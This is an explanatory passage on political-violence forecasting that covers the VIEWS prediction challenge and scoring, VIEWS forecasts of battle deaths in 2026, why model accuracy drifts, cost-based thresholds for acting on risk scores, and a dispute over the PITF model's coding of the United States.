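PRIO reported the standings in February 2025, when results were available for only part of the forecast year. Conflictology led both the country and the map-square rankings. Patrick Brandt's Bayesian model and an observed Markov model came next in the country ranking. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) describes the Markov model, which defines several conflict states in advance, estimates the chance of moving from one to another, and predicts deaths separately for each state. PRIO did not report the models' scores, so the size of the gap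 is unclear.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, a combination of tree-based models from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, was runner-up for map squares in February and finished the full forecast year first among the teams' entries at that level. Because this ranking covers only the teams' entries, it does not show whether the model also overtook conflictology.

For the earlier test years, where the margins are known, the table compares the team's global model with the best of five benchmarks in each year. It uses CRPS, which measures the error of a whole forecast distribution, so lower scores are better.

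| Year | *Forests* model | Best benchmark | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 4% |

The model outperformed the alternatives every year, but its advantage in 2021 and 2022 was almost negligible. Deaths rose enormously in those years, largely because of the war in Ethiopia, and the errors on a few extremely violent squares far outweighed all the others. Forecasting no deaths anywhere scored 0.940 in 2021, barely worse than the model.

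The same study reports a much larger lead on the binned log score, where the tree-based model scores below 0.09 and conflictology about 0.86. Most of this lead is an artefact of scoring conflictology on only 12 past counts for each square, because the score adds one imaginary forecast to each of its 11 bins. Even if all 12 counts fall in the right bin, the probability there is only 13/23, which gives a score of 0.82. The challenge organisers expanded the 12 counts to 1,000 before scoring and got an average of 0.09. The model's lead over that score is only about 0.01.

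The model identified dangerous places better than dangerous months, and its false alarms were mostly in squares near active fighting. In one square in Cameroon, close to the Nigerian border, more than 99% of its simulated outcomes had no deaths, but a significant number of people then died. Conflictology would do no better at predicting a new conflict, because after twelve months without deaths it forecasts peace with certainty. It still ranks at the top, which shows that much of the score comes from wars already under way.

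A single forecast year is also a small test, because a model could win by happening to suit an unusually violent or quiet year without being the best in general. At country level, conflictology's error was 9 deaths in 2019 but 124 in 2022. Canada's defence department and armed forces launched another forecasting challenge in 2024, with VIEWS as technical partner, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026).

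Publishing forecasts in advance matters because researchers can always claim that a later model would have done better. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, report substantially more accurate forecasts than VIEWS up to a year ahead, using a small neural network. They ran the comparison after the events, so they could have adjusted the design after seeing the results. Their death counts also appear to include more kinds of violence than the state-based conflict VIEWS was forecasting, which would put VIEWS at a disadvantage. DynAttn may well be better, and publishing its next forecasts in advance would be the way to show it.

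### Battle deaths in 2026

In December 2025, VIEWS published forecasts of battle deaths for 2026. UCDP usually releases its annual figures in June, so the latest full-year counts are still those for 2025. The comparison below therefore shows how large a fall in violence VIEWS forecast, measured from the preliminary 2025 counts that PRIO published with the forecasts.

| Country | Deaths, January–October 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Change in monthly average |
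|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 28,300 | −60% |
| Palestine/Israel | 14,000 | 7,700 | −54% |
| Sudan | 7,200 | 4,300 | −50% |

The 2026 forecasts for the ten deadliest countries add up to 51,600 deaths. UCDP's final data for 2025 include about 164,000 deaths in fighting that involved a state. Even if another 25 countries each had 1,200 deaths, the number forecast for tenth-placed Burkina Faso, the 2026 total would be only about half the 2025 figure.

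A fall is plausible in Gaza, where the parties agreed a ceasefire in October 2025. The forecasts for the other two wars look low. PRIO says the forecasts allow for the wars in Ukraine and Gaza ending, and that VIEWS tends to err on the conservative side. If the only possibilities were that the war in Ukraine continued all year at its 2025 rate or stopped on 1 January, an average of 28,300 would imply a 60% chance that it stopped, which is higher than most analysts would have put it.

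Training on the logarithm of deaths, which Hegre's slides include, may be part of the reason. Suppose a country is equally likely to have 1,000 or 100,000 deaths. The mean is 50,500, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10,000. Unless the modeller corrects for this, forecasts for the deadliest wars will be too low even when the model's probabilities are correct.

Sudan's forecast more than doubled in the month before publication, as the fighting there worsened. Hegre called it a clear warning that the situation might get much worse, but the forecast was still for half as many deaths a month as in 2025, which by itself would suggest an improvement. The forecast also leaves out the deliberate killing of civilians, so VIEWS could predict battle deaths in Sudan exactly and still miss most of the people killed.

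### Why accuracy drifts

The causes of instability can change, but a model fitted to earlier years still assigns the affected countries their old risks. During the Cold War, foreign support kept some governments and rebel movements going. When that support ended, the risks changed even in countries whose income and institutions had hardly changed. The Arab uprisings raised the risk for autocracies that had looked safe for decades.

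Measurement can change even if the causes of instability do not. A new team of coders may apply the label "factional" more freely, or a source may stop updating. Real-time forecasts may also use less complete data than the model was trained on. Teams in the VIEWS challenge had UCDP's final data up to 2023 but only preliminary monthly counts for early 2024. If preliminary counts miss deaths that researchers find later, a model trained on final data will receive inputs that understate the size of an escalating war.

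A model's measured accuracy can also fall when its true accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose its true hit rate is 60% in every decade, with 21 onsets in each. The measured rate would vary by about 11 percentage points by chance, and the best of five decades would typically reach 72%. Researchers who publish the model after its best decade will probably see it do worse in the next one. This selection effect may explain part of a fall from 86% to 35%, but it can't explain all of it.

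*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* provides direct evidence that a model's past performance is a poor guide to its future performance. The team built one version by choosing, for each region, the combination of global and regional models that had recently performed best. Choosing based on one or two years of performance gave worse forecasts than using three years, and using five brought no meaningful improvement. The team attributes this to large year-to-year changes in performance, which mean that last year's best model often isn't next year's.

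### What re-estimation can repair

Forecasters usually respond to drift by refitting the model as new data arrive. This works best for correcting the general level of risk. If onsets become half as common everywhere, lowering the constant in a logistic regression corrects all the probabilities, and a few years of data may be enough to do it. Even this correction can fail if the trend reverses. A model recalibrated to the relative calm of the early 2000s would have understated the amount of conflict in the 2020s.

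Changed coefficients take much longer to correct. Suppose the odds ratio for factional democracy had dropped from 37 to 5 in 2005. Ten years later, a modeller could add 17 new onsets to the 117 in the original data. The new cases would make up only 13% of the total, so the refitted odds ratio would still be roughly 29. The modeller could instead discard the old data, but with only 17 onsets, an estimated odds ratio of 37 would have a confidence interval from about 3 to 500. Giving recent years extra weight is a compromise, but there are too few onsets to show which weights are best.

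Refitting also can't supply a missing predictor. A model without data on protest in neighbouring countries can't respond to the spread of the Arab uprisings, whatever its coefficients. Refitting can't restore a discontinued data source or make a model as accurate as it seemed when tested on a favourably chosen period. In each of these cases the forecaster has to change the model, and the new version has no record of published forecasts.

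Forecasters may not notice a decline in a model's accuracy for years. Suppose that a model's hit rate falls from 86% to 60%. At the pace of 2005 to 2014, ten onsets take about six years to accumulate. Six or fewer hits out of ten would be reasonable evidence of a decline, since a model with an 86% hit rate would do that badly only 4% of the time. But in almost 40% of such periods, the weakened model would still catch seven or more onsets, and the decline would go unnoticed.

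## Turning a risk score into a decision

Even a model that keeps its accuracy gives only a probability. Whether a 7% risk of instability justifies action depends on what the action costs and how much harm it would prevent.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose that an action costs *C* whether or not a crisis is coming, and averts a loss of *B* if one is. If the probability of a crisis is *p*, the expected gain from acting is

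*pB* − *C*

which is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*. The threshold is therefore the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. The table applies this rule, with invented costs, to a country with a 7% risk, which was the PITF model's precision in its test on 1995 to 2004.

| Action | Cost | Loss averted if a crisis is coming | Threshold | Expected gain at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
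| Extra monitoring | $0.5 million | $20 million | 2.5% | $0.9 million |
| Mediation mission | $10 million | $200 million | 5% | $4 million |
| Peacekeeping force | $400 million | $2 billion | 20% | −$260 million |

A 7% risk justifies monitoring and mediation but not force. In 93% of such cases no crisis will follow, but that would not make the monitoring a mistake.

The averted loss, *B*, is the hardest number to estimate because it must account for the chance that the intervention fails. If a war would cost $20 billion and the force would prevent one war in ten, *B* is $2 billion. The one-in-ten rate has to come from evidence about what interventions achieve, which a forecasting model does not contain.

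The probability also has to be well calibrated. Without the correction for sampling, the PITF model's risk estimate would have been 57%, and the force would have appeared to gain $740 million.

Researchers often choose thresholds without considering the consequences of false alarms and missed crises. For example, Goldstone and colleagues compared models using an equal-accuracy cut-off, which stays the same whether the planned response is a phone call or an invasion.

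Kennedy (2015), in *Making useful conflict predictions*, notes that because onsets are rare, it is hard both to estimate a model and to choose a threshold, and compares the PITF team's case-control approach with several machine-learning methods. Cost-sensitive methods weight onsets during training by the cost of a missed onset relative to that of a false alarm. For the mediation mission, a false alarm wastes $10 million and a missed onset forgoes a net gain of $190 million, so the weight is 19. A well-fitted model with that weight and a 50% cut-off raises the alarm at a true risk of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, the same threshold as in the table. Publishing unweighted probabilities is more flexible because each user can then apply a different threshold.

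### Watch lists of fixed length

A watch list contains the same number of countries every year, whatever their risk, which suits an office with a fixed number of analysts. In a calm year, though, the list may include countries whose risk is too low to justify the expense, and in a violent year it may leave out countries well above the threshold.

A list can also be too long even when its average risk is high enough. In the PITF test, the rate for the top fifth was 7%, but it was 11% in the top tenth and 3% in the next tenth, which is below the 5% threshold for mediation. The table shows what a government would have gained over the ten years by sending a mission to every country on its list, using the invented costs above.

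| Countries receiving a mission | Missions | Onsets reached | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 125 | 14 | $1.55 billion |
| Top fifth | 251 | 18 | $1.09 billion |
| All | 1,246 | 21 | −$8.26 billion |

Extending the list from a tenth to a fifth reaches four more onsets but lowers the gain by $460 million. With the shorter list, 111 of the 125 missions still go to countries where no onset followed, so a forecast can be worth a lot even when most of its alarms are false.

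Mueller and Rauh weigh the cost of unnecessary interventions against the damage that conflict causes. They found that forecasts from news text remained useful on this measure for countries without recent violence, where the risk is low and false alarms are most common. A single-year calculation may understate the value of preventing a first outbreak, because most outbreaks in their data were relapses and preventing the first could avert later ones.

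These gains depend on the model staying accurate. From 2005 to 2014, the top fifth contained only six of the 17 onsets, and sending another 250 missions there over that period would have lost about $1.3 billion.

A simple rule may be a better choice than a complicated model if it forecasts as well. In *Predicting Conflict*, Celiku and Kraay (2017) found that a threshold classifier performed best overall among the methods they compared. They also valued its transparency, and considered what their results meant for the World Bank's classification of fragile and conflict-affected countries.

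### Triggers for early aid

Some aid agencies want forecasts to trigger funding automatically. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is planning a fund, the Financing for Shock-Driven Food Crisis Facility, that would pay for aid before a food crisis becomes severe. The FAO presented an updated blueprint in September 2025 (FAO, 2025).

VIEWS is helping to design the part of the fund that deals with conflict. PRIO reports that its researchers are developing a conflict index for the fund and supplying forecasts to a situation room that monitors food security risks. The work includes a method for parametric insurance, which pays out when an agreed index passes a set level, without waiting for a damage assessment. When PRIO submitted its report in February 2026, the fund had not launched and the project was still in research and development.

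The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Assessing the technical feasibility of conflict prediction for anticipatory action* found insufficient justification for relying on conflict models alone to trigger early aid, because they are poor at predicting new conflicts and the connection between predicted conflict and humanitarian need is unclear. The second problem is especially relevant to FAO, because VIEWS forecasts deaths in fighting and the fund needs to anticipate hunger. VIEWS is developing forecasts of the number of people in need, but had not finished them by February.

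False alarms may be less wasteful for food aid than for other uses of a forecast, because food sent to a poor region can still help people if no war breaks out. The risk threshold for sending it can therefore be lower.

### Warnings that prevent the crisis

When governments act on a forecast and reduce the risk, the forecast looks wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives 200 countries a 7% risk, so 14 onsets are expected. Governments send mediators to all 200 and halve the risk, and seven onsets follow. An evaluator who compares the 7% forecast with the observed 3.5% will conclude that the forecast was twice the true risk.

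Refitting the model on these outcomes could be dangerous. The refitted model would rate countries of this kind as fairly safe. Governments might then stop sending mediators, and the risk would return to 7%.

Forecasters may also be tempted to excuse a bad model by claiming that its warnings prevented instability. In this example, 193 countries stay stable, but 186 of them would have stayed stable without mediators. A stable year after a warning is therefore very weak evidence that the warning prevented anything.

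Evaluators can separate the two explanations only if they know who acted, where and when. That information is often secret. PRIO knows that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, but it rarely learns how because of political sensitivities. A confidential log of actions, opened to evaluators after a few years, would help.

If an agency records each country's risk score and whether it received help, evaluators could compare countries just above the alarm threshold with those just below it, since their risks are nearly equal and only the first group received help. When there is too little money for every flagged country, the agency could also choose among them by lottery, and evaluators could compare those chosen with the rest. Both designs need a lot of data. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the annual risk of civil war from 7% to 3.5% requires about 630 country-years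 in each group. With 25 flagged countries a year split evenly between the groups, collecting them would take about 50 years. Evaluators would do better to measure more frequent outcomes, such as violent protests or displacement, although a fall in these doesn't guarantee a fall in civil wars.

### The dispute over the United States

Armitage's *Scored on the CIA's Instability Model* (13 September 2026) argued that the United States was in the PITF model's highest-risk category for civil war, coup or collapse. Crosscheck examined the claim in *Did the CIA's Instability Model Put the US in the Highest-Risk Category*, published the next day, and rated it "mixed", finding that the country had met the criteria in 2020 but that academics, not the CIA, had scored it.

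The table summarises the codes since 1967 in *United States*, by the Center for Systemic Peace. The Center produces the Polity data and had US government funding for it through the PITF until 29 February 2020. The last column runs from 1 (unlimited executive power) to 7 (the strongest limits).

| Period | Polity score | Political competition | Limits on the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1967 – August 1974 | 8 | Factional | 7 |
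| August 1974 – November 2016 | 10 | Competitive | 7 |
| November 2016 – March 2019 | 8 | Factional | 7 |
| March 2019 – February 2020 | 7 | Factional | 6 |
| February – November 2020 | 6 | Factional | 5 |
| November 2020 – January 2021 | 5 | Factional | 4 |
| January 2021 – January 2025 | 8 | Factional | 7 |
| Since 20 January 2025 | 0 | Factional, restricted | 1 |

Armitage is right about the category. The Center codes US presidential elections as fully competitive throughout this period. Combined with factional competition, that makes the country a partial democracy with factionalism, the PITF model's riskiest type of government. It has been in that category since 8 November 2016, not just since 2020. Its Polity score fell to 5 in 2020, making it an "anocracy", only because the Center lowered the code for limits on the executive, which the model does not use. Armitage also writes that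 Polity stopped scoring the country in 2020. The downloadable data end in 2018, but the Center's notes and country file continue to 2025.

The Center wrote that the 2016 change put the United States at high risk under the PITF model. But the model has three other predictors, so a country with the riskiest type of government is not necessarily among the riskiest countries. By the model's odds ratios, a partial autocracy at the 75th percentile of infant mortality has slightly higher odds of instability than a factional democracy at the 25th. The United States also has only two land neighbours, so it cannot meet the model's condition of conflict in four neighbouring countries.

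The category also does not give a probability of civil war. The political scientist Barbara Walter, who served on the task force, put the risk at 4% a year for countries that combine anocracy with factionalism, according to the National Press Foundation. Walter added that the risk "goes up by 4%" every year those features persist. This is roughly true of the cumulative risk, which reaches 34% after ten years, but the annual risk stays at 4%. Walter told KPBS (2025) that civil war was unlikely in the near future, a much milder view than Armitage's headline might suggest.

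The 4% is an average for a group of countries, and applying it to the United States assumes that it resembles the others. Goldstone and colleagues gave "all OECD countries" as examples of full democracies, so most of their evidence on factional democracies probably came from poorer or newer ones. Their formula assumes that factionalism multiplies the odds of civil war by the same amount everywhere. If a rich full democracy had a 0.1% annual risk, becoming factional would multiply its odds by about 16, raising its risk to 1.6%. The 0.1% is invented, and the data contain too few onsets in such countries to estimate the actual risk well.

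American history doesn't settle the matter. The Center codes the country as factional from 1854, six years before the first state seceded. It also codes 1967 to 1974 as factional, and no civil war followed. The two factional periods since 1967 add up to about 17 years. A country with a 4% annual risk would have a 50% chance of avoiding civil war for that long, and one with a 1.6% risk would have a 76% chance.

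People who are worried about the United States can reasonably reply that wealth and long-established institutions do not prove that a country is safe. The PITF record includes onsets of instability in France in 1958 and the United Kingdom in 1971, and Marshall and Cole found that nearly two-thirds of factional periods led to instability. Excluding the United States because it seems exceptional would also be a judgement, which the model's builders did not make for other countries.

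The Center goes further and says that instability has already begun. It records the eight-point fall in the score on 20 January 2025 as an adverse regime change and a "presidential coup", although its country file still lists no PITF events for the United States. If that coding is right, the 2016 warning came true, though not as a civil war. A model of onsets should then no longer forecast an event that has already happened. But the Center coded both the warning and the outcome, and it dated unlimited executive power from the first day of a presidential term, before courts or Congress had much time to respond. V-Dem's 2026 report, which Armitage cites, also found a historic decline but moved the United States down only one category, from liberal to electoral democracy.

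For many decisions, the difference between 4% and 1.6% would not matter. A precaution against civil war is worthwhile at a 4% risk if the losses it would avert are more than 25 times its cost, and at a 1.6% risk if they are more than 62.5 times its cost. A cheap measure to protect election officials might be worthwhile at either risk, while an expensive one that restricted civil liberties might not be worthwhile even at 4%.
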